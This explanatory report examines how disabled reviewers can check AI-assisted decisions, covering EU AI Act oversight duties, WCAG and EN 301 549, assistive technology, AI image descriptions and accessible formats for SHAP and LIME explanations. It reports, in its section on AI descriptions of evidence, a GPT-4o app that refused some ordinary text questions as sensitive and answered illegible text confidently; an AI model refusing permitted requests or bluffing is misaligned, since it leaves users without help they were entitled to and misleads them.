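# Accessibility of Human Review Interfaces for AI-Assisted Decisions

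## What a reviewer must be able to do, and what accessibility means here

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions about people, such as whether a benefit claim looks wrong or an online post breaks a platform's rules. Often a recommendation takes effect only after an employee, called the reviewer, has checked it and decided the case. This check is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can disregard, change or stop what it does. The review screen is the software that shows the reviewer the case, the AI's output and the controls for deciding.

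Some reviewers are blind or have low vision. Others have limited movement in their hands, or a cognitive disability that affects reading, memory, attention or work with numbers. If such a reviewer cannot read the evidence or reach the button that rejects the AI's output, nobody has really checked the decision. Too little time can also keep a reviewer without a disability from really checking it. Researchers have rarely studied disabled professionals reviewing AI-assisted decisions. The closest evidence on reading and operating a screen comes from blind people using ordinary websites, so applying it to review screens is an inference.

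### Why a person checks at all

Legislators put a person between the recommendation and its effect as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes two older EU laws that use people in a similar way. The General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in some automated decisions with legal effects, and the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to take part when a user complains about a platform's moderation decision.

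Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that this always protects anyone. They argue that people easily become rubber stampers, especially where a system is complex or specialised, and that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in whoever has to monitor, interpret and intervene. Their concern applies to reviewers in general, but disability adds a simpler way for review to fail. A disabled reviewer may be trained, willing and sceptical, yet unable to access the one document that proves the AI wrong.

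While the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Disability Forum and allied groups warned that disabled people might be unable to use oversight interfaces. *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose oversight interface a disabled passenger cannot use. The Act as adopted contains an accessibility duty for high-risk systems. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, extend the concern to people who review AI output, and treat accessibility and plain language as prerequisites for oversight by a diverse group of reviewers. Their argument is hard to dispute, but they offer a software design and no user study.

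### One case, five steps

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim that an AI system has scored 0.82 for likely error. The screen shows a scanned payslip, a chart of the claimant's income, a letter from the claimant, an explanation chart showing which facts raised or lowered the score, and two buttons, Accept and Override. Accept confirms the AI's flag and holds the payment. Override replaces the AI's recommendation with a different decision, in this case to release the payment. The office aims to spend six minutes on each case. The AI is wrong about this claim because the claimant's income jumped in one month only when an employer paid several months of arrears at once, as the letter explains.

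The caseworker first has to notice that the case has arrived, that an AI has flagged it and that it is waiting for a decision. They then have to read the evidence in the payslip, the income chart and the letter.

Interpreting the AI's output is a separate task. A score of 0.82 might mean that 82 in every 100 claims with that score contain an error, or only that this claim ranks above most others. The caseworker needs to know which before giving the score any weight.

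To make the decision, the caseworker needs a working control and some sign that it has worked. Finally, the caseworker records the reason so that the claimant or a manager can follow it later. A failure at one step undermines the later ones, even when those steps work. For example, a caseworker who cannot read the letter may easily find the Override button but have no basis for using it.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

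Article 14(4) is useful well beyond the systems it governs, because it goes past demanding that a reviewer exist and lists what the reviewer must be able to do. The provider, meaning the organisation that supplies the AI system, has to deliver it in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** Reviewers need to know its capacities and limitations well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The caseworker should know, for instance, whether the system takes letters into account at all, and should be able to spot a morning on which every claim from one employer scores high.
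- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for people to decide on, which describes the benefits screen exactly.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly**, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. Here the tool is the explanation chart. If it exists only as a picture, a blind caseworker has one tool fewer than a sighted colleague.
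- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This takes in more than one button. The caseworker may want to set the score aside from the start, reject it after reading the file, or undo an acceptance from ten minutes ago.
- **(e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it**, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A single caseworker may not hold that power over a whole scoring system, in which case somebody else in the office must, and the caseworker needs a way to reach them.

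The list does not fully cover the five steps of the review. It does not mention recording a reason, and it only implies reading the evidence, since a reviewer could interpret the score correctly without opening the payslip. However, Article 14(1) refers to "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which brings the review screen into the requirement. Article 14(3) divides the measures into those the provider builds into the system and those the provider identifies for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

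### How people work with a screen

Assistive technology is the hardware or software that a disabled person uses to operate a computer. *Tools and Techniques*, from the web standards body the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lists screen readers, screen magnifiers, speech recognition and selection switches. It also describes adaptive strategies, such as larger text or a slower mouse, which need no special product.

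A screen reader turns screen content into speech or braille, one item at a time, and the user moves through the items with keyboard commands or touch gestures. Experienced users seldom listen to a page from top to bottom. Northern's *Experiencing the Web as a Near Totally Blind User* describes calling up a list of a page's headings, links or form controls with one keystroke. Unclear link text or unlabelled buttons make these lists close to useless. In the benefits case, proper headings let the caseworker jump from "Payslip" to "Letter" to "AI assessment" in seconds. Without them, the caseworker has to go through the screen item by item. Northern's account also criticises pages that refresh themselves and send the reader back to the top every few seconds, as a live case queue could.

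An inaccessible interface can keep a reviewer from noticing a case at all. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that some website consent notices do not come first in the screen reader's order or have no heading of their own, so blind and low-vision users must scan the whole page or miss the notice entirely. A reviewer could miss an AI flag in the corner of a case file for the same reasons. The paper also cites figures showing that 65.6% of screen reader users use NVDA, 60.5% use JAWS, and 71.6% have more than one screen reader. An office that has tested its review screen with only one screen reader has therefore learned little about how it works with the others.

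A user who relies on magnification sees the content, but only a small part at once. At 400% zoom, the window covers about a sixteenth of the area it does at normal size. The 0.82 and the payslip figure that undermines it may never be in view together, so the caseworker has to remember one while looking at the other. AccessWatch's *Why learn about assistive technology?* lists what helps: a layout that reflows into a single column at 400% zoom, a clearly visible focus indicator (the mark on the item that the next keystroke will act on), and related content placed close together.

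People who cannot use a mouse often work from the keyboard, and people who can use neither may rely on a switch. With a common method called scanning, a highlight moves from item to item and the user presses the switch when it reaches the right one, so each extra control ahead of Override adds to the wait. *How Do People with Disabilities Access the Web?*, a page from the vendor eSSENTIAL Accessibility, explains that many voice control users speak keyboard commands such as "tab". It also explains that a button's accessible name, the name the code gives to assistive technology, has to match the text on screen. If the button shows "Override" but the code names it "Reject score", a caseworker who says "click Override" may get no response.

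A cognitive disability can make parts of a review difficult even when the reviewer can operate every control. W3C's *Cognitive and learning in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* stresses that often only some functions are affected. A caseworker with dyslexia may struggle with the letter but have no trouble with the figures. For a caseworker with dyscalculia, which affects work with numbers, the 0.82 is the hard part, and W3C suggests using a progress bar instead of a percentage or alongside it. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or a brain injury may find it hard to resume a task after a distraction, such as a pop-up in the middle of a case. W3C also lists complex multi-stage forms and time-outs as barriers, and a six-minute target adds to the same difficulties.

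These needs can conflict. Content with fewer words and more numbers may be perfect for some people with dyslexia but unusable for people with dyscalculia, according to W3C's *Making content usable for people with cognitive and learning disabilities*. A blind reviewer can't use a progress bar unless its value is also given as text. A sensible interface offers the same fact in more than one form and lets the reviewer choose.

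### WCAG and EN 301 549

Accessibility standards turn these needs into requirements that a tester can check. The best known are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or WCAG. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* names AI web interfaces among the things to which they apply, so a browser-based review screen is plainly in scope. Version 2.2, which W3C published in October 2023, has 13 guidelines under four principles:

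- **Perceivable:** users can take in the content through a sense they have. A payslip that exists only as a scanned image fails a blind caseworker here.
- **Operable:** users can work the controls and move around, for example by keyboard alone.
- **Understandable:** users can follow both the information and the way the interface behaves.
- **Robust:** assistive technology can interpret the code reliably.

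Each guideline contains success criteria, which are testable statements at level A, AA or AAA. The levels are cumulative, so a page at level AA meets every applicable criterion at A and AA. UT Southwestern's guidance notes that WCAG recommends against requiring AAA for entire sites, because some kinds of content cannot satisfy all the AAA criteria. Conformance applies to whole pages, and when a task runs over several pages, all of them must conform. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build More Accessible Websites with WCAG 2.2* illustrates this rule with an online checkout. The rule also covers a claim review, so if the form for recording the reason fails, the review does not conform, however accessible the evidence page is.

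EN 301 549 is the European standard for digital products and services of all kinds, including hardware, documents and software outside the browser. It contains WCAG criteria and adds others. Its functional performance statements describe what people with different abilities need from a product, and there are eleven of them:

- use without vision, with limited vision, or without perception of colour
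- use without hearing, or with limited hearing
- use with no or limited vocal capability
- use with limited manipulation or strength, or with limited reach
- minimal triggers for photosensitive seizures
- use with limited cognition, language or learning
- privacy for people who use accessibility features

CanadaBuys' *Annex H ICT Accessibility Requirements* (2022) describes the statements as explanatory and non-testable. The testable requirements are in clauses 5 to 13, and an annex relates them to the statements. ETSI's draft revision, *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), renames the statements "criteria" but keeps the same division. Its criterion on limited cognition, for example, asks for features that make a product simpler to understand and operate, and the notes suggest adjustable timings and tasks broken into easy steps. The draft also recognises that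 a difference in ability may be permanent, temporary or situational, so it includes a caseworker with a broken wrist.

The finished revision, V4.1.1, came out on 2 September 2026 and moves the standard from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects it to take legal effect on 16 December 2026, when the European Commission is due to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then the 2021 version remains in force.

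The statements are useful for checking a screen before anyone tests it. For example, if the explanation chart in the benefits case uses red bars for facts that raised the score and green bars for facts that lowered it, a caseworker who cannot tell red from green needs another cue, such as a plus or minus sign.

### Meeting a standard, being usable, and catching errors

"This review screen is accessible" can mean that the screen meets a standard, that a particular person can use it, or that this person catches the AI's errors when using it. A supplier can prove the first claim without proving the other two.

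The best-known evidence for the gap between conformance and use is *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012), in which 32 blind people carried out everyday tasks on 16 websites, with ten people to each site. They ran into 1,383 problems, and the success criteria of WCAG 2.0 covered only 50.4% of them. The team looked widely for sites that conformed at level AAA and found one, with no violations. Its ten users still met 51 problems, six of them rated catastrophic. Users of another site, which had 216 recorded violations, also met 51 problems, but 15 of those were rated catastrophic.

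The standard is still worth following, since sites that conformed to the older WCAG 1.0 gave users significantly fewer problems than sites that did not. The auditors checked only home pages, so some of the problems on the AAA site may have come from inner pages that fell short. Both WCAG and screen readers have also changed since then. W3C itself acknowledges, in a summary of WCAG 2.2 reproduced in AccessibleEU's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2024), that the guidelines cannot address every type, degree and combination of disability.

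Some of the gap exists because software cannot easily judge meaning. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an airline's logo with the text alternative "red, white, and blue bird". An automated check passes the logo because it has a text alternative, but a human sees that the text should name the airline. A payslip with the text alternative "scanned document" would also pass, but a blind caseworker could not learn the claimant's pay from that text.

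Other failures appear only when somebody uses the screen. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialog with correct labels that opens while the keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. If this dialog asked for the reason for an override, the caseworker would press Override, hear nothing new, and be unable to tell whether the decision had gone through.

Worse, people may not know what they have missed. Bigham, Lin and Savage gave blind and sighted participants web tasks in which the answer was easy to find, hard to find, present but inaccessible, or absent. According to the summary in A11y Paradise's *The Effects of "Not Knowing What You Don't Know" on Web Accessibility*, blind participants succeeded on 95.1% of the easy tasks but only 24.6% of the inaccessible ones. They also frequently confused the hard, inaccessible and impossible tasks, which sighted participants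 could tell apart. For a reviewer, this matters more than lost time, because a caseworker whose screen reader announces the claimant's letter as "image" may conclude that the file doesn't explain the jump in income, and accept the 0.82 in good faith.

Full access to the file would still not guarantee a good review. A caseworker with no disability can read the letter, understand the chart, reach both buttons and still accept the wrong score out of haste or trust in the machine, as experiments on automation bias have shown. A WCAG audit would not detect this, and neither would a task-completion study, in which pressing Accept on a wrong score counts as completing the task. To detect it, the office would have to place a seeded error, an AI output known to be wrong, among the real cases and see whether the caseworker overrides it while using their own assistive technology and working to the usual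 six-minute target.

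## Reading the evidence: documents, tables, charts and images

The caseworker in the benefits office can overrule the 0.82 only with evidence from the file. Suppose the file shows that the claimant normally earns 1,200 euros a month. The employer paid the usual amount in January, nothing in February, March and April, and 4,800 euros in May, which covered that month's 1,200 plus 3,600 in arrears. In June the pay was 1,200 again. The total from January to June is 7,200 euros, exactly six months' normal pay.

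A sighted caseworker can piece this together quickly from the payslip, the income chart and the letter. A colleague who uses speech, braille, magnification or altered colours may get only part of it, and which part depends on how each item was prepared. The argument for the repairs is based mostly on WCAG and on how assistive technology works, not on studies of disabled caseworkers.

### Scanned documents

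A scanned payslip is an image of text, so speech and braille can convey only its text alternative, if it has one. WCAG 2.2 success criterion 1.1.1 (Level A) requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". In this file, the alternative has to include the pay lines, because a label such as "May payslip" leaves out how much the claimant received and for what.

The best repair is to obtain the employer's original file, which usually contains real text. If that isn't possible, the office can use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image to text and have someone check the amounts against the scan. Claimants send whatever they have, often a phone photo, so this work belongs in the office's intake process. The work also matters for files that the caseworker downloads and opens outside the browser. W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2.2 to Non-Web Information and Communications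 Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* (2023) explains how the criteria apply to such documents, but it is only guidance. EN 301 549 sets requirements for them.

Magnifying a poor scan also magnifies the blur. Faint print is also hard to read. Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large text, including text inside images. The ratio is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Mid-grey text (#999999) on white has a ratio of about 2.85:1 and fails. For a caseworker who reads light text on a dark background, the contrast setting may recolour the page but leave the scan as a glaring white block. Real text solves these problems because the caseworker can choose its size and colours.

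### Tables and forms

Converting the payslip to text can destroy its structure. The payslip has two columns, "This month" and "Year to date", and three rows for basic pay, arrears and the total. If the code does not mark the headers, a screen reader may give the caseworker only a run of numbers: 1,200, 2,400, 3,600, 3,600, 4,800, 6,000. The last figure is the total for the year so far, but the caseworker could easily mistake it for May's income.

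This breaks criterion 1.3.1 (level A), which requires any relationship shown by the layout to also be available to assistive technology or stated in text. With the row and column headers marked up, the caseworker can move to a cell and hear "Arrears, this month, 3,600".

Blind people already encounter this damage when apps read paper documents to them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who use such apps in daily life. One, who sometimes reads work documents with Microsoft's Seeing AI, heard the date 10/01 read as October 1st when it meant January 10th. An app also mixed up the columns of a student's class timetable, making it unclear which professor taught which class.

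The app also lost information from forms. It read the label beside a checkbox without mentioning the checkbox, and it skipped the blank answer spaces between questions. An empty field can be evidence in a benefits file, so a usable transcript of the claim form would include a line such as "Other income this month: left blank".

### Charts and coloured flags

The income chart also needs a text alternative, and a careless one could mislead. "Line chart of monthly income with a sharp peak in May" is accurate, but it makes the income look suspicious, in line with the AI's assessment. The caseworker needs the monthly values: 1,200 in January, nothing from February to April, 4,800 in May and 1,200 in June. The caseworker can then add up the six months and see that the May peak only makes up for the three months without income. The fix under 1.1.1 is a short summary of the chart and a properly marked-up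 table of its data. Charts that explain the AI's score also need an explanation of what the plotted numbers mean.

Red and green dots for high and low scores in the list of waiting cases raise the same problem as red and green bars in the explanation chart, and a blind caseworker gets no information from them unless they have text alternatives. High-contrast settings can also replace a page's background colours, which removes any flag that consists only of a coloured background. Criterion 1.4.1, at level A, forbids using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. Adding the words "High risk" beside the dot fixes the problem.

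### Side-by-side comparisons and video

Review screens often show two items side by side, such as a claimant's declared income and a payslip, so that the reviewer can spot differences. Criterion 1.4.10 (level AA) requires most content to fit a narrow window without scrolling in two directions. W3C sets the width at 320 CSS pixels, equivalent to a 1,280-pixel window at 400% zoom. If the two columns stay side by side at that zoom, a caseworker using magnification has to scroll sideways to read each line, and the screen fails the criterion.

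Meeting the reflow requirement does little to help a reviewer compare the declared income with the payslip. If the columns reflow into one, the screen passes, but the declared income may now sit several screens above the payslip figure it should match. The scan does not have to reflow at all, because W3C's *Understanding Reflow* exempts graphics and video, which would be unusable if they were cut up and stacked. Complex data tables are also exempt.

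A better fix is to put the facts in one short entry: "May: declared 1,200, payslip 4,800, difference 3,600, arrears on payslip 3,600." This also helps screen reader users, who would otherwise hear the whole left column before the right. If the screen marks differences only with yellow shading, it also fails WCAG 1.4.1, and 1.3.1 if the code doesn't mark them either.

Video is rare in benefits files, but people who review online posts see it routinely. At level AA, WCAG 2.2 requires audio description (a narration of what is visible) for prerecorded video (criterion 1.2.5) and captions for live video (criterion 1.2.4). A platform is unlikely to have a narration ready for every upload that its AI flags. WCAG also allows a site to declare partial conformance where users supply content that the site does not control, so review software may have a good conformance report even when the evidence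 inside it is inaccessible. Somebody still has to describe the video, and an AI model is the cheapest option.

### When an AI describes the evidence

The office could take the same shortcut with the payslip by skipping the transcription and giving the caseworker a vision-language model, a type of AI that answers questions about images in text. The model would give a fluent description of the payslip, but the caseworker would then be checking one AI output, the 0.82, against another, the description, rather than against the payslip itself.

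Choudhury (2026) explains in *The Perceptual Gap* that most methods of explaining an image model's output point back to the image, for example with a heat map over the parts that mattered. A blind user can perceive neither the image nor the map. People can read a description in words, hear it or feel it in braille, but the description can also be wrong, and a blind user still has no access to the original image. Choudhury asks how people can contest an AI's errors "when they are incapable of perceiving the ground truth".

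Few researchers have taken up the question. Choudhury searched four leading accessibility and human-computer interaction venues and found 147 papers that matched terms for accessibility, AI and explainability. Only five were relevant, and another five came from elsewhere. The search left out broader words such as "trust" and "uncertainty", so it probably missed some work.

Choudhury also separates the parts of a description that a user can verify by touch, hearing or smell from those that the user cannot, such as colour. What a user can verify also depends on context. A blind person can check what is in the background of a photo taken at home, but not of one taken outdoors. A caseworker cannot check a payslip on a screen by touch or smell, but can check its arithmetic. If the model gives basic pay as 1,200, arrears as 3,600 and the total as 4,800, the figures add up. If it gives the total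 as 4,300, the caseworker knows that something is wrong without seeing the page. However, an arithmetic check cannot catch a line that the model left out along with its amount.

The best field data on how often such descriptions mislead come from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024 and submitted 551 diary entries. The app's first description of a photo was free of invented detail in 91.8% of entries. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, 22.2% received an answer containing something false.

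The app performed worst on questions about text and graphics, which are the questions a caseworker would ask. It gave false information on 54 of 156 such questions (34.6%) and declined to answer 28, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. The errors were often small and plausible, such as giving a dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Refusals were inconsistent. The app read one participant a full letter about salary payments but would not give others a name or address. When text was illegible, the app tended to answer confidently anyway.

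Most of this use was at home, and the researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. About 9% of entries came from work settings, for tasks such as reading printed materials and setting up a printer. Eight participants used the app to describe their own computer screen when their screen reader failed. A caseworker with an inaccessible review screen might well do the same.

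GPT-4o is an old model, and the error rate for a current one is probably lower. In an earlier diary study by the same research group, only 32% of an older captioning model's descriptions earned the top accuracy score. Progress has been fast, but an office would still need to measure its own model's error rate on the kinds of documents it handles.

Some transcription errors are particularly awkward for reviewers because they hide the oddities reviewers are meant to notice. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, and had 15 systems transcribe them. Many vision-language models replaced the altered words with the expected ones. Traditional OCR never restored the original word when the letters of an English word were scrambled, but Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, did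 so for 27% of these words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, for 59%. Errors also spread to the unaltered words nearby, where one model made 7.3 times as many as on clean pages.

The choice of model matters a great deal, since Google's Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none of the scrambled words. The experiment changed letters in ordinary words and did not test amounts of money, so it is unclear whether a model would turn an unusual 4,800 into a more typical 1,800. If it did, the description could omit the one anomaly that decides the case.

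*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that models corrected spelling inconsistently when transcribing, so a reviewer cannot learn to allow for the corrections. One model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. The traditional OCR system in the comparison kept the writers' spelling but misread some characters, so reviewers need to check its output too.

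### How blind people check AI descriptions now

Most evidence about checking comes from people who were using consumer apps on groceries, clothes, post and household devices, and who were not deciding other people's cases.

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind and low-vision screen reader users for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One scans the barcode on a can, then checks whether the AI's description matches it. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. If the AI behaves strangely when a document or money is at stake, a third gives up on it and calls a human volunteer.

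The barcode is the most promising of these for case review because it provides a record that does not depend on anyone interpreting a picture. Repeated photographs help when the problem is the angle or the light, but a caseworker normally has one fixed scan. Asking the same model about the same file three times may expose random variation, but it will not expose a consistent error, such as misreading a smudged 3 as an 8 every time.

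Sakib and colleagues also describe a "self-blame bias", in which people blame their own camera work for failures that might have been the model's fault. One participant described this as "garbage in, garbage out". A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study was also unsure whether the app or the photo was to blame. Caseworkers rarely take the photo themselves, which may weaken the effect, though they could just as easily blame the claimant's bad scan rather than the model. A review screen could help by reporting image quality separately, for instance "the lower third of this page is blurred".

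The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used a wider range of methods. They felt packaging, compared two apps, ran letters through a separate scanner, or asked somebody nearby. One participant asked an app to read the extension number on a work phone, then dialled the number to see whether that phone would ring, but reached a school counsellor instead. Familiar errors needed no checking, since anyone who hears a web address ending in "dot corn" knows that it should be "dot com". Misread amounts of money are harder to notice because 3,600 and 8,600 are equally plausible.

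Contesting an answer was less reliable than checking it. When the participant with the phone objected, the app apologised, but another user could not get it to correct "hiking pole" to "white cane" in its description of a photo. Some people wanted confidence scores so they could drop a bad reading early and find a human, while others did not want more information to get through. One participant doubted that a score could mean much when the software has no original to compare its output with.

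Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people, who found checking easiest when they already knew something about the content. One caught a wrong measurement that way, without any warning from the system. Participants preferred a human for financial and medical matters. An experienced caseworker who has read thousands of payslips has an advantage in checking one, because they know what it should contain. That knowledge helps least with unusual cases, where the AI's score and its description are probably both most likely to be wrong.

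### What makes a check independent

The most direct way for two AI systems to make the same error is to work from the same faulty input. Suppose the office's OCR software drops the arrears line from the payslip, and both the scoring system and the describing model use the resulting text. The scoring system counts the whole 4,800 as regular pay, the description mentions no arrears, and the caseworker takes the agreement as confirmation. Having the describing model read the original image instead removes this source of shared error.

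Different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

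A rough calculation shows how much this weakens a cross-check. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors were independent and they guessed among three wrong answers, they would agree on a wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%, of items. If the second model instead fails on 40% of the items that the first gets wrong, and the 60% agreement rate applies when both fail, the figure rises to 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4%. The cross-check would then miss about seven times as many errors. The 10% and 40% are invented for illustration, and an office would have to measure its own rates.

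Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. These questions tested knowledge in text, and models may share fewer errors when reading scans. Voting can work on images. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models that marked invented passages in image descriptions and came first in three of four languages in a competition. However, its members were specially trained for that task, unlike an off-the-shelf second model.

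Showing users where AI descriptions disagree may be more useful than settling the disagreement by vote. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people, who each looked for unreliable claims about nine images. For each image, they received a single description, a list of nine descriptions (three each from three models), or a merged version of the nine with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. On average, they flagged 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list, and 2.62 with the merged version, which is 4.9 times as many as with a single description.

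Most of the extra flags were justified. In total, participants caught 7 incorrect claims with single descriptions and 63 with the merged version, while false alarms rose from 5 to 13. Some false alarms occurred because only one or two models had mentioned a true detail. Average trust fell from 5.78 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the plain list too much to process, since a screen reader user has to remember each description while listening to the next. Eleven ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements first.

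This is the strongest evidence that blind users can catch errors in AI descriptions without seeing the image, but it has two limits for case review. The study used difficult or ambiguous images and asked participants to look for problems, whereas caseworkers have a decision to make and mostly handle unremarkable documents. The method also relies on disagreement between models, so users get no warning when all three misread a payslip in the same way. For payslips, comparing a vision-language model's output with traditional OCR may be more useful than comparing it with a similar model's output, because OCR and vision-language models tend to make different errors.

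Structured source data avoids the reading problem. If the employer's payroll system or the tax authority supplies the May payment as separate fields for amount, type and period, the caseworker reads the same record as everyone else, and no model has to interpret a picture. This protects only against misreading. A payroll feed that records 4,800 for May without labelling the arrears is accurate but incomplete, and may be what led the AI to flag the claim, so the caseworker would still need the letter.

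The remaining check is a human reader. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three AI models on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting differs greatly from reading a letter, but a sighted colleague who looks at the original at least does not depend on the same software. The colleague should read the relevant lines aloud, word for word, before seeing the score or the AI's description. Otherwise they may confirm what they expect to find. It makes sense to reserve this check for the items the decision depends on, here the arrears line on the payslip and the sentence in the letter that explains it.

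## AI explanations for reviewers who cannot use a chart or heatmap

A caseworker who has read the payslip and the letter still needs to know why the AI scored the claim at 0.82. The chart on the review screen comes from an explanation method, a technique that shows which inputs influenced an AI's output. These methods calculate numbers, but software usually displays them as a picture, so a blind caseworker may get the score without the reasons for it.

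The closest test of AI explanations for a disabled professional involved three people with sight loss, who tried a screen designed for a fictional blind traffic manager. The other evidence comes from studies of blind people reading charts and disabled people using consumer AI, and from experiments on the general public.

### What SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compute

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) splits a score into one contribution per input. It starts from a base value, the model's average score over a reference set of cases, and adds the contributions:

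f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the score for case x, φ₀ is the base value, and each other φ is the contribution of one input. Suppose the base value for benefit claims is 0.20 and three facts matter in this one:

0.82 = 0.20 + 0.35 (irregular income) + 0.17 (address change) + 0.10 (missing document)

The missing document is a payslip for February.

The software finds each fact's contribution by adding the facts to the base value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that fact makes. For facts it has not yet added, it substitutes values from the reference cases. Suppose irregular income adds 0.30 when it comes before the address change and 0.40 when it comes after, because the model treats the combination as a warning sign. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so the contribution is 0.35. The address change adds 0.22 or 0.12, for an average of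 0.17, and the missing payslip always adds 0.10.

Because of this averaging, a caseworker can't correct the score by subtracting the contribution of a fact they have explained away. Subtracting income's 0.35 from 0.82 leaves 0.47, but the model would score the same claim with ordinary income at 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.10, or 0.42. Some SHAP software reports contributions in log-odds rather than on the scale from 0 to 1, so the screen has to state the unit.

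The contributions describe how the model produced the score, so they can be accurate even when the score is wrong. Irregular income did raise this claimant's score by 0.35, but the income was irregular for an innocent reason.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the claim and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They may not add up to the score, and because the copies are altered at random, a second run may give slightly different weights. Software normally shows LIME weights as horizontal bars, with one colour for each direction. SHAP results also appear as bars, or as a plot with one dot per case.

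Grad-CAM explains models that work on images. Suppose the office had a second AI that checked scanned payslips for tampering. Inside such a model, filters respond to patterns at different places in the image. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the output depends on each filter in a late layer and combines the filters' responses into one map:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ)

Each A is the grid of one filter's responses. Each α is the average gradient of the output with respect to that grid, which measures how much the output would change if the responses changed slightly. Software stretches the resulting map over the scan as a heatmap, which might mark the area around the figure 4,800 on the payslip in red.

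### One explanation in four formats

A bar chart of the SHAP result has three bars, all pointing the same way, with the longest for income. A sighted caseworker sees almost at once that income matters about twice as much as the address. The chart shows proportion and order, but not the exact values unless the designer prints them. A blind caseworker gets nothing from the chart if it has no text alternative. A caseworker using magnification may see the end of a bar without its label.

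The same result as a sorted list of sentences would read:

- This claim scored 0.82. The average claim scores 0.20.
- Irregular income raised the score by 0.35.
- An address change raised the score by 0.17.
- A missing payslip for February raised the score by 0.10.

A text version of the chart keeps every name, value and direction in the same order, and it works in speech, in braille and at any text size. It doesn't show proportions at a glance, but a short phrase such as "more than half of the increase" can convey them.

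A table suits a caseworker who wants to check the sum or look up one figure:

| Fact | Effect on score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | none | 0.20 |
| Irregular income | raised by 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Address change | raised by 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Missing February payslip | raised by 0.10 | 0.82 |

Words such as "raised by" are safer than a plus or minus sign, because some screen reader settings skip the minus. A table preserves the arithmetic, but a screen reader user has to remember its layout while moving from cell to cell.

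Of the alternatives to a chart or heatmap, sound loses the most information. The screen could play one note per fact, with a higher pitch for a larger contribution. *Accessible Fine-grained Data Representation via Spatial Audio* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared pitch with direction, where negative numbers came from the listener's left, zero from straight ahead and positive numbers from the right. The 26 participants, ten of them blind or low-vision, listened to whole numbers from −10 to 10. Pitch worked better for judging which of two numbers was larger, while direction worked better for telling positive from negative and for identifying the exact number.

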